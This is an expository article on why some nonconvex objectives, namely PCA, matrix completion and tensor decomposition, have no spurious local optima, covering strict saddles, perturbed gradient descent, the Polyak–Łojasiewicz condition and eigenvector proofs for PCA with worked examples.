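# Why nonconvex training objectives can have no spurious local optima: results for PCA, matrix completion and tensor decomposition

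## What it means for an objective to have no spurious local optima

Training a machine-learning model usually means minimising an objective function, which measures how badly the model fits its data for given values of its adjustable numbers, or parameters. The standard method is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the objective falls fastest. If the objective is convex, shaped roughly like a single bowl, gradient descent ends up at the bottom. Most objectives in modern machine learning are nonconvex. They can have many valleys, and gradient descent may settle in a shallow one. The bottom of such a valley is a spurious local optimum, meaning that no nearby point has a lower objective value but some distant point does.

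Nonconvex minimisation is intractable in general. Ma (2020) points out in *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* that even minimising a degree-4 polynomial is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every instance in time polynomial in its size unless P = NP. Yet gradient descent routinely solves certain problems whose objectives are degree-4 polynomials. This is possible because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases in a family, and other cases can be easier. It has been proved that an important group of the solvable problems have no spurious local optima, and that an algorithm can escape every non-optimal point where it might stall.

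### Three problems

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for a few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of data. In matrix form, it approximates a symmetric matrix M by a product UUᵀ, where U has only a few columns. Take the 2×2 matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and let U be a single column u = (u₁, u₂). The product uuᵀ has entries u₁², u₁u₂ and u₂², so u = (2, 1) reproduces M exactly. The objective is the squared error f(U) = ½‖UUᵀ − M‖², where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Written out for the example it is

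½[(u₁² − 4)² + 2(u₁u₂ − 2)² + (u₂² − 1)²],

a polynomial of degree 4. The vector (−2, −1) does just as well as (2, 1).

Matrix completion is the same task with most of the entries missing. Suppose one viewer rates two films 4 and 2, and another viewer rates the first film 2 and has not seen the second. If a single factor of taste explains the table, its rows are proportional and the missing rating is 1. The objective sums the squared errors over the known entries only.

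In tensor decomposition, the data form an array with more than two indices. A fourth-order tensor has four, and the simplest kind, a⊗a⊗a⊗a, has the entry aᵢaⱼaₖaₗ in position (i, j, k, l). The task is to recover the vectors a, called components, from a sum T of several such tensors. For example, let the components be the perpendicular unit vectors a₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and a₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). The sum has sixteen entries, and the components cannot be read off any single one. The first entry, for instance, is 0.6⁴ + 0.8⁴ = 0.5392. But for a unit vector u, the quantity T(u, u, u, u) = (a₁·u)⁴ + (a₂·u)⁴ equals 1 when u is a component or its negative, and falls to ½ halfway between two components. So one can find a component by maximising this quantity over unit vectors, or by minimising its negative. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2015) lists hidden Markov models, topic models,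 mixtures of Gaussians and independent component analysis among the statistical models that one can learn this way. When the components are perpendicular unit vectors, they are unique up to order and sign, so the optima are isolated points. In PCA, by contrast, the optima form continuous families when U has two or more columns.

### Gradient, curvature and the conditions for a minimum

The gradient ∇f(x) collects the slopes of f at x along each coordinate. The Hessian ∇²f(x) is the matrix of second derivatives, and it gives the curvature: along a unit vector v the curvature is vᵀ∇²f(x)v. Together they describe f near x. A small step of length t along v gives

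f(x + tv) ≈ f(x) + t v·∇f(x) + ½t² vᵀ∇²f(x)v.

If the gradient is not zero, a short enough step against it lowers f, so a local minimum must have zero gradient. This is the first-order condition, and points that meet it are called stationary points. At a stationary point the first-order term is zero, so if some direction has negative curvature, a small step along it, forwards or backwards, lowers f. A local minimum must therefore also have a Hessian with no negative eigenvalues, which is the second-order condition. Points that meet both conditions are called second-order stationary points. A saddle point is a stationary point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum.

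The one-column PCA example has a saddle at u = (0, 0), where f is 12.5. Moving from there along (2, 1) lowers f, and moving along (1, −2) raises it. A smaller example is PCA for the 1×1 matrix M = 1, with objective f(u) = ½(u² − 1)². Its derivative 2u(u² − 1) is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Its second derivative 6u² − 2 is 4 at the two outer points, which are global minima, and −2 at 0, which is a local maximum.

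The two conditions are necessary for a local minimum but not sufficient. Ma's example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂³. At the origin the gradient is zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so the origin is a second-order stationary point. It is not a local minimum, because the curvature along the x₂ axis is zero there and the cubic term makes f(0, −t) = −t³ negative for every t > 0. At a stationary point, a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues is sufficient, a standard fact that Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) recall in *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*. The hard cases are stationary points where the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and no negative ones.

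### Why the absence of bad minima is not enough

Gradient descent can fail to find a global minimum even when every local minimum is global. For example, f(x) = x⁴/4 − x³/3 has derivative x²(x − 1) and a single local minimum, at x = 1, which is the global minimum. But the derivative also vanishes at 0, where the curve flattens out before continuing downwards. If gradient descent starts anywhere to the left of 0, with a small enough step size, it converges to 0 and never reaches the minimum.

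A small random perturbation would fix the method here, since any point slightly to the right of 0 moves on to 1. In many dimensions no fix works in general, and a proof in another paper by Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function*, helps explain why. They showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a polynomial of degree 4 has a local minimum. The proof starts from another NP-hard problem, deciding whether a graph (a set of points, some of which are joined by lines) contains r points no two of which are joined. From the graph they build a polynomial of degree 4 that has a local minimum exactly when the graph contains no such set.

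For two points and r = 2, the polynomial is ½(x₁² + x₂²)² if a line joins the points, and it has a minimum at the origin. If no line joins them, the polynomial is ½x₁⁴ + ½x₂⁴ − 2x₁²x₂², which equals −t⁴ at the point (t, t) and so has no minimum anywhere. Both polynomials have zero gradient and zero Hessian at the origin. They are easy to distinguish with two variables, but with thousands, telling them apart is as hard as the graph problem. Every polynomial in the family satisfies "all local minima are global", since only the origin can be a local minimum and, when it is, it is also the global one. The polynomials without a minimum fall without limit, which no training objective does, but the difficulty does not depend on this. It arises because an algorithm at the origin would have to search for a way down with no information from first or second derivatives.

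The remedy is to assume that such points do not occur. A strict saddle is a saddle point with strictly negative curvature in some direction. Roughly, a function has the strict saddle property if all its saddle points are strict. Local maxima must also have a direction of strictly negative curvature, and *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) counts them as saddles. The saddle in the one-column PCA example is strict, with curvature −10 along (2, 1), but the origin in the example x₁² + x₂³ is not.

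For a statement about running time the rough version is too weak, because an algorithm never lands exactly on a stationary point. It passes through regions where the gradient is tiny but not zero, and there too it needs a usable slope or a usable curvature. Ma therefore gives the definition with three numbers. A function is (α, β, γ)-strict saddle if every point x satisfies at least one of these conditions:

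- the gradient at x has length at least α;
- the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at x is at most −β;
- x lies within distance γ of a local minimum.

The function ½(u² − 1)² satisfies this with α = 0.5, β = 1 and γ = 0.2. The second derivative is below −1 when |u| is less than 0.4, and the slope exceeds 0.5 in magnitude when |u| is between 0.4 and 0.8 or above 1.2. All remaining points lie within 0.2 of one of the minima at ±1. A full landscape proof has to produce the same kind of division into regions in many dimensions.

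### How noise leaves a saddle

Researchers have proved that these problems have benign landscapes, meaning that every local minimum is global and every other stationary point has a direction of strictly negative curvature. Any method that reliably reaches local minima on such a landscape therefore reaches a global one. The remaining question is whether a method that uses only gradients can reach a local minimum. The gradient is zero at a saddle, so gradient descent started exactly there does not move, even though the Hessian shows a direction out.

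The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₂² shows how a small random push lets gradient descent escape a saddle. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) also uses this example. With step size ¼, each step of gradient descent halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 3/2. A point with x₂ = 0 therefore converges to the saddle at the origin. If the point is pushed off the axis by one millionth, x₂ passes 1 after 35 steps. The escape time depends on the logarithm of the push's size, so even a tiny push is enough. Finding the right direction doesn't require computing the Hessian, because a random push almost surely has a component along x₂, the direction in which f decreases, and the gradient steps amplify that component while shrinking the rest.

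Ge and colleagues used this to prove the first guarantee of its kind. At each step, their noisy gradient descent estimates the gradient from a random sample of the data, adds a random vector of length 1, and steps against the sum, scaled by a step size η. They assume that f is bounded, that its gradient and Hessian change at a bounded rate, and that it satisfies a version of the strict saddle condition. Then, with high probability, the method is within a distance of order √η of a local minimum after on the order of 1/η² steps. Both orders omit logarithms and factors polynomial in the dimension and the other constants. If all local minima are global, that point is close to a global minimum.

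The proof keeps a running account of how far the objective falls.

1. Where the gradient is large, one step lowers f by an amount of order η² on average.
2. Near a strict saddle, the noise and its amplification lower f by an amount of order η, within at most about 1/η steps. To prove this, Ge and colleagues compare the real path with the path on the quadratic approximation of f, which they can compute exactly, and show that the two stay close for long enough.
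3. Near a local minimum, the iterate stays put with high probability.

Away from the minima, the objective therefore decreases by at least order η² per step on average. Its total decrease is bounded, so the iterate must come near a minimum within about 1/η² steps.

In Ge and colleagues' theorem, the third condition requires the function to be strongly convex around each local minimum, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount. The tensor objectives they had in mind satisfy this, but PCA with several columns does not, because its optima form continuous families along which the objective is flat. Two years later, Jin and colleagues proved a result without this requirement. Their algorithm runs ordinary gradient descent and adds a small random perturbation when the gradient is small, provided that a set number of steps have passed since the last perturbation.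 It finds a point where the gradient has length at most ε and no curvature is below −√(ρε), where ρ bounds how fast the Hessian can change.

If ε is below α and √(ρε) is below β, the point the algorithm returns has too small a gradient to meet the first part of the strict saddle condition and too little negative curvature to meet the second, so it must lie within γ of a local minimum. The theorem also assumes bounds on the rate of change, which hold only in a bounded region for a degree-4 polynomial because its gradient changes ever faster far from the origin. Applying the theorem to PCA therefore requires showing that the iterates stay in such a region.

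The number of steps in this result grows like ℓ(f(x₀) − f\*)/ε², where x₀ is the starting point, f\* is the minimum value and ℓ bounds how fast the gradient changes. Gradient descent has the same bound for reaching any point with a small gradient, including a saddle. Avoiding saddles adds only a factor that grows like the fourth power of the logarithm of the dimension d. The earlier guarantee of Ge and colleagues needed at least d⁴ steps. Jin and colleagues got this improvement by bounding the volume of the region near a saddle where gradient descent gets stuck. The region is a thin band, so a random perturbation is very unlikely to land in it. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the guarantee to stochastic gradients, with a bound of order 1/ε⁴ steps in place of 1/ε².

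Escaping strict saddle points seems hard without randomness or abrupt decisions. Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos (2026) illustrate the obstacle in *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* with the double well (x² − 1)², which is twice the 1×1 PCA objective. An update rule that moves downhill must push points just left of 0 further left and points just right of 0 further right. A continuous rule must therefore leave 0, the local maximum, where it is. The three researchers prove more generally that, unless two complexity classes believed to be different are equal, no efficiently computable continuous update rule can guarantee that it stalls only at approximate second-order stationary points, even for functions on the unit square.

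According to the same paper, finding an approximate second-order stationary point is complete for PLS, a class of local search problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. This is compatible with Jin and colleagues' theorem because "polynomial time" there means polynomial in 1/ε, whereas in the hardness result it means polynomial in the number of digits of ε. Ten more decimal digits of accuracy multiply 1/ε by ten billion. Ma thinks this hardly matters for machine learning, because the data contain statistical errors that make very high accuracy pointless.

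Ge and colleagues also compared two objectives for finding all the components of random ten-dimensional tensors with perpendicular components. One was the squared reconstruction error, the obvious choice. The other was a sum of correlations between the candidate vectors, which is zero exactly when the candidates are the true components. They had proved that this second objective is strict saddle and has no spurious minima. Searches using it converged within 10,000 iterations every time, while searches using the reconstruction error sometimes did not and often went through long stretches with little progress. The experiment shows that the choice of objective can matter a good deal for the same problem. Ge and colleagues attributed the difference to saddles without significant negative curvature, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

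### What plain gradient descent does

Many practitioners don't deliberately add noise, and in the limit a random starting point is enough without it. Du and colleagues restate a 2016 theorem by Jason Lee and co-authors, by which gradient descent converges to a second-order stationary point with probability one if the step size is below 1/ℓ, the starting point comes from a continuous distribution, and the method converges. The lecture notes *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) state geometrically that the starting points from which the method converges to a strict saddle form a set of zero volume. For x₁² − x₂², this set is the x₁ axis. *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (2026) extends the underlying instability argument to step sizes that change during the run, provided that their sum is infinite and they satisfy a technical condition.

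None of this bounds the time gradient descent takes to reach a minimum. If it starts very close to the set of points from which it never escapes a saddle, it stays near that saddle for a long time, and Du and colleagues built a function f on which this happens from practically every starting point. The path to a minimum passes d saddles, one for each dimension. Near the first, f falls along x₁ and rises along every other coordinate; near the second, it falls along x₂ and rises along the others, and so on. While gradient descent escapes the first saddle, x₁ grows but x₂ shrinks towards zero. Gradient descent therefore arrives at the second saddle very close to the set from which it can't escape, and the longer the first escape took, the closer it is. If the upward curvature has strength L and the downward curvature has strength c, the time from the start until it passes the second saddle is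 at least (L + c)/c times the time until it passes the first, and the same factor applies again at each further saddle.

In the smooth version of the construction, the factor is about 3.7. Gradient descent has still not reached a minimum after 3.7ᵈ⁻¹ steps, or roughly 136,000 steps for d = 10 and 69 billion for d = 20. This result holds for a uniformly random starting point in the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, and Du and colleagues extend it to Gaussian starts. Perturbed gradient descent needs only polynomially many steps on the same function, because a fresh perturbation at each saddle undoes the squeezing. Simulations by Du and colleagues for d = 5 and d = 10 agree with this. The time plain gradient descent spent at each saddle grew by a constant factor from one to the next, while the perturbed version spent about the same time at each. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential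 Time* (Zuo, 2020) obtains an exponential slowdown with a function of only two variables.

These examples were constructed as worst cases. Du and colleagues say that plain gradient descent may do well on functions with special structure, such as the matrix square root problem, where other researchers had proved that a reasonable random start keeps the iterates away from all the saddles. A proof that a new objective has a benign landscape therefore guarantees that perturbed gradient descent converges quickly, but it guarantees only where plain gradient descent eventually ends up. Bounding the time plain gradient descent takes requires a separate argument.

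### Convexity and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

A benign landscape is a weaker property than convexity, which also leads gradient descent to a global minimum. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, and the midpoint between two minima is also a minimum. The objectives for PCA, matrix completion and tensor decomposition lack this midpoint property, so none of them is convex. In the 1×1 PCA example, both 1 and −1 are minima, but their midpoint 0 is a local maximum. In PCA, u and −u always have the same error, so the objective is nonconvex whenever the solution is nonzero. With several columns, the objective is nonconvex even close to a minimum, because the minima lie along curved sets and a short straight line between two of them passes through points with higher error.

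The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, PL for short, comes closer. Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz published it independently in 1963, and Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, look back on how their own 2016 article brought it into wide use in machine learning. A function f with minimum value f\* satisfies it if, for some μ > 0 and every x,

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f\*).

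The inequality means that the gradient can be small only where f(x) is close to the optimal value f\*. If the gradient is zero, the left side is zero and f(x) must equal f\*, so every stationary point is a global minimum and there are no saddle points.

The PL inequality also gives a convergence rate for gradient descent, without added noise or use of the Hessian. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most ℓ, a gradient step of size 1/ℓ lowers f by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2ℓ), which by the PL inequality is at least (μ/ℓ)(f(x) − f\*). Each step therefore multiplies the gap f(x) − f\* by at most 1 − μ/ℓ, so the gap shrinks geometrically.

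PL functions need not be convex. Karimi and colleagues' standard example is x² + 3 sin²x, whose second derivative, 2 + 6 cos 2x, is −4 at x = π/2. The function is concave near that point but still slopes towards its only minimum, at 0. However, Karimi and colleagues know of no simple way to check whether a function is PL, the sum of two PL functions need not be PL, and μ may be so small that the guaranteed rate is useless for any realistic number of steps.

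The condition fails for PCA, matrix completion and tensor decomposition because their objectives have stationary points that are not global minima. For example, the function ½(u² − 1)² has zero slope at u = 0, but its value there is ½ and its minimum is 0, so no positive μ satisfies the inequality. As Ma notes, proofs for matrix factorisation therefore cannot rely on gradients alone and have to use curvature to distinguish the saddles from the minima.

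*Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock, 2026) proves that the minima of a smooth PL function on Euclidean space always form a connected set, and that if this set is bounded, it is a single point. An objective with two minima, u and −u, therefore cannot satisfy PL, whatever its values elsewhere. PCA with several columns cannot satisfy it either, because its set of minima is bounded but contains infinitely many points.

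PL is also strictly stronger than the condition that every stationary point is a global minimum. Boumal and colleagues give the polynomial (x²y − x − 1)² + (x² − 1)², whose only stationary points are its global minima at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), where it is zero. There is no saddle between them because the lowest pass recedes to infinity. The polynomial is not PL because its minima are disconnected.

The global condition also fails for neural networks, because their training objectives have stationary points that are not global minima, in some cases including non-strict saddles. A local version can still hold. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin) shows that sufficiently wide networks satisfy a PL-type inequality in a ball around their random starting point, and that gradient descent then finds a global minimum inside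 that ball.

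## Principal component analysis: the proof by eigenvectors

Principal component analysis starts with a set of data points, such as the heights, weights and ages of a thousand people, with the averages subtracted. M is the covariance matrix of the data, and vᵀMv is the variance of the data along a unit vector v. An eigenvector of M is a nonzero vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv for some number λ, called its eigenvalue. If v is a unit eigenvector, then vᵀMv = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance along v. Because M is a symmetric d×d matrix, it has d perpendicular unit eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d, ordered so that λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. The principal components are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

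The classical proof that PCA has no spurious local optima lists all the stationary points of the objective ½‖UUᵀ − M‖² and checks the curvature at each. These points are built from eigenvectors of M.

### The proof for one column

Let U be a single column x. Multiplying out the square gives

f(x) = ½‖xxᵀ − M‖² = ½‖x‖⁴ − xᵀMx + ½‖M‖².

This function is nonconvex whenever M is not zero, because along the line of points tv₁ it equals ½(t² − λ₁)² plus a constant, which has the double-well shape of the 1×1 example.

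The gradient is 2(‖x‖²x − Mx), and the curvature along a unit vector v is

4(x·v)² + 2‖x‖² − 2vᵀMv.

Ma gives the proof in two steps, here with the factor 2 that Ma's formulas drop.

**Step 1.** If the gradient is zero, then Mx = ‖x‖²x. A nonzero stationary point is therefore an eigenvector of M, and its squared length is its eigenvalue. Conversely, each unit eigenvector v with a positive eigenvalue λ gives two stationary points, √λv and −√λv. The origin is also stationary, but it must be checked separately because the zero vector is not an eigenvector.

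**Step 2.** Suppose x is a stationary point whose eigenvalue λ is smaller than λ₁. Since M is symmetric, λ(x·v₁) = (Mx)·v₁ = x·(Mv₁) = λ₁(x·v₁). Because λ ≠ λ₁, x·v₁ = 0, so the first term of the curvature along v₁ is zero. The second term is 2λ by Step 1, and the third is −2λ₁. The curvature is therefore 2(λ − λ₁), which is negative, so x is not a local minimum. At the origin the same formula gives −2λ₁, which is also negative.

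Only eigenvectors with eigenvalue λ₁ and squared length λ₁ remain. At any stationary point with eigenvalue λ, both ‖x‖⁴ and xᵀMx equal λ², so the loss is ½(‖M‖² − λ²). All the remaining points therefore have the same loss. Because f grows without limit far from the origin, it has a global minimum, which must be one of these points. Since they all have the same loss, they are all global minima.

The argument allows several eigenvectors to share the eigenvalue λ₁. If M is the 2×2 identity matrix, every nonzero vector is an eigenvector and f(x) = ½(‖x‖² − 1)² + ½, so the minima form the unit circle around a single local maximum at zero. Zhang, Qu and Wright (2020), in *From Symmetry to Geometry*, study the same shape in a toy version of phase retrieval, where the task is to recover a complex number from measurements of its magnitude.

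When the gap between λ₁ and λ₂ is small, the saddle at the second eigenvector is hard to leave, but the loss there is close to the minimum. If the eigenvalues are 3, 2.99 and 1, the most negative curvature at this saddle is only −0.02, so gradient descent needs many steps to get away. The loss there is 5, and the minimum is about 4.97. This is why the constants in the strict saddle property depend on M.

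The proof needs two facts: stationary points are eigenvectors, and eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular. The first, from Step 1, lets us equate ‖x‖² with an eigenvalue below λ₁. The second makes the term 4(x·v₁)² zero. Otherwise this term, which is never negative, could cancel the negative curvature along v₁. For instance, if x could make an angle of 45 degrees with v₁, the curvature would be 4λ − 2λ₁, which is positive when λ exceeds half of λ₁.

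### A worked example

Let M = diag(3, 2, 1), the 3×3 matrix with 3, 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are the coordinate directions e₁, e₂ and e₃. The gradient has the entries

2x₁(‖x‖² − 3), 2x₂(‖x‖² − 2), 2x₃(‖x‖² − 1).

For all three gradient components to be zero, each coordinate must either be zero or be multiplied by a bracket that equals zero. Since ‖x‖² can equal at most one of 3, 2 and 1, at most one coordinate is nonzero. That leaves seven stationary points.

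| Stationary point | Loss | Curvature along e₁ | Along e₂ | Along e₃ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −6 | −4 | −2 | local maximum |
| ±e₃ | 6.5 | −4 | −2 | 4 | saddle |
| ±√2e₂ | 5 | −2 | 8 | 2 | saddle |
| ±√3e₁ | 2.5 | 12 | 2 | 4 | global minimum |

The direction e₁ leads down from every point that is not optimal:

- From the origin, a move of length t along e₁ gives the loss 7 − 3t² + ½t⁴.
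- From ±e₃, it gives 6.5 − 2t² + ½t⁴.
- From ±√2e₂, it gives 5 − t² + ½t⁴.

Moving in a straight line along e₁ from either kind of saddle lowers the loss to 4.5 at best, because the vector keeps its original component, which worsens the fit. Turning the vector toward e₁ lowers the loss further. Starting from √2e₂, we replace the direction e₂ by cos θ e₂ + sin θ e₁ and choose the best length for each angle θ. The loss is then 7 − ½(2 + sin²θ)², which falls steadily from 5 at the saddle to 2.5 at a global minimum as θ goes from 0 to 90 degrees.

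### Several columns

When U has r columns, a zero gradient means MU = U(UᵀU). Since UᵀU is an r×r matrix and not a number, we need a factor rotation to get eigenvector equations. UᵀU is symmetric, so it has r perpendicular unit eigenvectors. Let R be the orthogonal matrix with these as its columns, and replace U by UR. This doesn't change UUᵀ or the loss, and the new point is still stationary. Its columns w₁, …, w_r are perpendicular to each other, so the equation separates into Mwₖ = ‖wₖ‖²wₖ for each k. Each column is therefore either zero or an eigenvector whose squared length is its eigenvalue, as in Step 1.

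If the eigenvalues of M are distinct, this means that the possible matrices UUᵀ are exactly the sums of λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ over sets S of at most r eigenvectors. Each such matrix agrees with M on the eigenvectors in S and sends the others to zero. Its loss is half the sum of λᵢ² over the eigenvectors not in S, so the loss is smallest when S contains the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

Any other choice omits some eigenvector vⱼ from the top r, and U then has a column wₖ that is either zero or an eigenvector with an eigenvalue smaller than λⱼ. Move that column along vⱼ and leave the others alone. For a change Δ of the matrix U, the curvature is

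‖UΔᵀ + ΔUᵀ‖² + 2⟨UUᵀ − M, ΔΔᵀ⟩,

where the angle brackets multiply two matrices entry by entry and add up the results. Here the first term is 2λₖ, because wₖ is perpendicular to vⱼ. The second is −2λⱼ, because vⱼ is perpendicular to all the columns of U. The total is 2(λₖ − λⱼ), with λₖ = 0 for an empty column, and it is negative.

With d = 10, r = 3 and distinct positive eigenvalues, there is 1 way to choose no eigenvectors, 10 ways to choose one, 45 to choose two and 120 to choose three, for a total of 176 matrices UUᵀ. Only the matrix made from the top three eigenvectors is a local minimum. The zero matrix is a local maximum, and the other 174 are saddles. Each nonzero UUᵀ comes from infinitely many matrices U, which differ by factor rotations.

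Adding a column can turn a global minimum into a saddle. For M = diag(3, 2, 1) and r = 2, the matrix U with columns √3e₁ and 0 still has a loss of 2.5, but the minimum is now 0.5. Moving the zero column toward e₂ lowers the loss, with curvature −4 in that direction. A zero column is never optimal if M has an unused eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue.

### How the result arose, and what unequal weights do to it

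The several-column result goes back at least to Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*. Simulations had led several people to believe that local minima were not a serious obstacle in training neural networks, but Baldi and Hornik pointed out that nobody had an analytical result to support this. They analysed the simplest case, a network of linear units with one narrow hidden layer, and showed that it performs PCA when it learns to reproduce its input. If the eigenvalues are distinct and positive and there are p hidden units, each choice of p eigenvectors gives a stationary point. The eigenvectors with the p largest eigenvalues give the only minimum, local or global, and all other choices give saddles.

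To prove the saddle part, they took a choice of eigenvectors that contains uⱼ but omits some uₖ with a larger eigenvalue, and replaced uⱼ by uⱼ + εuₖ, rescaled to length 1. This lowers the error by ε²(λₖ − λⱼ)/(1 + ε²), which is positive for every nonzero ε. They also showed that stationary points using fewer eigenvectors than the network has room for are saddles. In the example with d = 10 and r = 3, these make up 56 of the 176 matrices.

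For PCA itself, Baldi and Hornik judged standard algorithms that compute eigenvectors directly to be superior to gradient descent by the standards of numerical analysis. They were interested in gradient descent because it also applies to networks for which no such direct method exists.

Srebro and Jaakkola (2003), in *Weighted Low-Rank Approximations*, proved the corresponding result for approximating any rectangular matrix A by a product UVᵀ. They characterised the stationary points by sets of eigenvectors of AᵀA and concluded that all the objective's "local minima are global". They also found that, when the set is full and the eigenvalues are distinct, a saddle has one direction of negative curvature for each pair of a chosen eigenvector and an omitted one with a larger eigenvalue. In the 176-matrix example, a U made from the first, second and fourth eigenvectors has one such direction,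 and a U made from the last three has 21.

In a companion to the 1989 paper, Baldi remarked that saddles with lower error are harder to escape because they have fewer directions of escape. This is exactly right for one column. In the table for diag(3, 2, 1), the number of negative curvatures falls from three to two to one as the loss falls. For several columns it is only a tendency. For example, when M = diag(10, 4, 3, 2, 1) and r = 2, the saddle that uses the eigenvalues 10 and 1 has a loss of 14.5 and three directions of escape, but the saddle that uses 4 and 3 has a loss of 52.5 and only two.

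Srebro and Jaakkola's paper was mainly about a harder problem, in which each entry's squared error has its own weight. Such weights are useful when some entries of A are noisier than others, but they generally destroy the eigenvector structure. In the unweighted problem, one can choose the columns of V to be perpendicular unit vectors, which simplifies the equations for all the rows of U at once. With weights, each row of U has its own weighted version of VᵀV, and no single choice of V simplifies them all.

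An exception is a table of weights in which each entry is a row factor times a column factor, because rescaling the rows and columns of A then recovers the unweighted problem. With other weights, spurious local minima can appear. Srebro and Jaakkola showed this for the best rank-one fit to the 2×2 matrix with rows (1, 1.1) and (1, −1). With equal weights, there is a single minimum up to rescaling of the factors. As they raised the weights on the two diagonal entries, a second minimum with a higher error appeared. In their experiments, gradient methods with a long-range search for the step size were still very effective at avoiding such minima.

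Missing entries are a special case of this, with weights 0 and 1, so the eigenvector proof does not carry over to matrix completion. Ma notes that one cannot solve the equation for the stationary points there, or rely on exact perpendicularity when checking their curvature, and therefore gives a second proof of the PCA theorem that does not use eigenvectors.

### Unequal noise levels

Ordinary PCA treats all data points alike, which is inefficient when they come from sensors of different quality. Heteroscedastic (unequal-variance) probabilistic PCA divides the data into groups and gives each group its own noise level. It has applications in monitoring air quality and analyzing astronomical spectra. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) determined when the method's objective stays benign in *On the Benign Optimization Landscape and Geometry of Heteroscedastic Probabilistic PCA*.

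In their model, each data point is a random combination of K perpendicular signal directions plus Gaussian noise. The signals have strengths λ₁ > … > λ_K > 0, and the noise in group l has variance s_l. The task is to maximise

F(Q) = q₁ᵀA₁q₁ + … + q_KᵀA_Kq_K

over all matrices Q whose columns q₁, …, q_K are perpendicular unit vectors. The matrix Aₖ adds up the data's variation over the groups and gives group l a weight proportional to λₖ/(s_l(λₖ + s_l)), so noisier groups count for less.

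The eigenvector argument may fail because the weights depend on the column as well as the group. With a single group, all the Aₖ are multiples of one matrix and have the same eigenvectors, but with several groups their eigenvectors generally differ, and no formula for the stationary points is available.

Wang and colleagues get around this by replacing each Aₖ with its expected value. That value is a multiple of the true signal covariance plus a multiple of the identity matrix, so the matrices again share the same eigenvectors. The resulting problem is a special case of maximising the trace of QᵀAQB for symmetric matrices A and B. Every stationary point of this general problem is either a global maximum or a strict saddle, where the objective curves upwards in some direction. They acknowledge that Nicolas Boumal had already proved this in 2023. Their own proof works directly on the matrices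 Q and constructs an explicit escape direction at each non-optimal stationary point.

The escape directions are rotations of two kinds. The first turns a column of Q towards an unused eigenvector with a larger eigenvalue, as in ordinary PCA. The second rotates two columns together when their eigenvectors are in the wrong order. For example, suppose two signals have variances 3 and 2, and the two columns have weights 2 and 1. Matching the larger variance with the larger weight gives 3·2 + 2·1 = 8, and the reverse gives 3·1 + 2·2 = 7. Starting from the reverse order, rotating the two columns together through an angle θ raises the value from 7 to 7 + sin²θ.

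Ordinary PCA has no counterpart to this second rotation, because its columns all have the same weight and rotating them does not change the objective. With unequal weights, the optima no longer form a continuous family. For the expected objective, they are 2ᴷ isolated points, given by the true signal directions in the right order, each with either sign.

For the objective computed from actual data, the conclusion holds with probability at least 1 − L/n, where L is the number of groups and n the number of samples, under these conditions:

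- The signal strengths and noise variances in the weights are fixed estimates, computed from separate data.
- The estimates are positive, and the estimated signal strengths are strictly ordered.
- The number of samples exceeds a bound that grows with L(d log d + log n).

Every stationary point is then a global maximum or a strict saddle, and the objective curves downwards in all directions near each global maximum. The estimates don't have to be accurate, but poor ones can increase the number of samples needed. The curvature is weaker when the estimated signal strengths are close together, and badly underestimated noise variances magnify the random fluctuations in the data.

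The proof treats the objective computed from the data as a small perturbation of the expected objective. If the perturbation is small enough, every stationary point of the real objective lies near one of the expected objective. Near a strict saddle of the expected objective, the real objective still curves upwards in some direction, so the nearby stationary point is also a strict saddle. Near an optimum, the real objective curves downwards in every direction, so it has at most one stationary point there. Flipping the signs of columns maps each optimum's neighbourhood onto the others without changing the objective, so the stationary points in these neighbourhoods all have the same value and are all global maxima.

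This is a weaker guarantee than the exact calculation gives for ordinary PCA. The sample bound contains constants that the proof shows are positive but does not compute, and they may depend on the dimension. A user therefore cannot calculate from the theorem how many samples are enough.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues are small but agree with the theorem. They used 100 samples in 20 dimensions, split into two groups with noise variances 0.2 and 0.1, and three signals. On each of three data sets, gradient ascent with the true parameters reached the same value from four random starting points, up to numerical error. They then estimated the parameters from the same data used in the objective, which is convenient in practice but breaks the independence condition. The runs still converged at a steady geometric rate. However, the plots compare each run only with its own final value, so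 they do not establish that this value was the best possible. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the landscape is provably benign when the parameters are estimated this way.

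## Rotational invariance and the aligned direction of improvement

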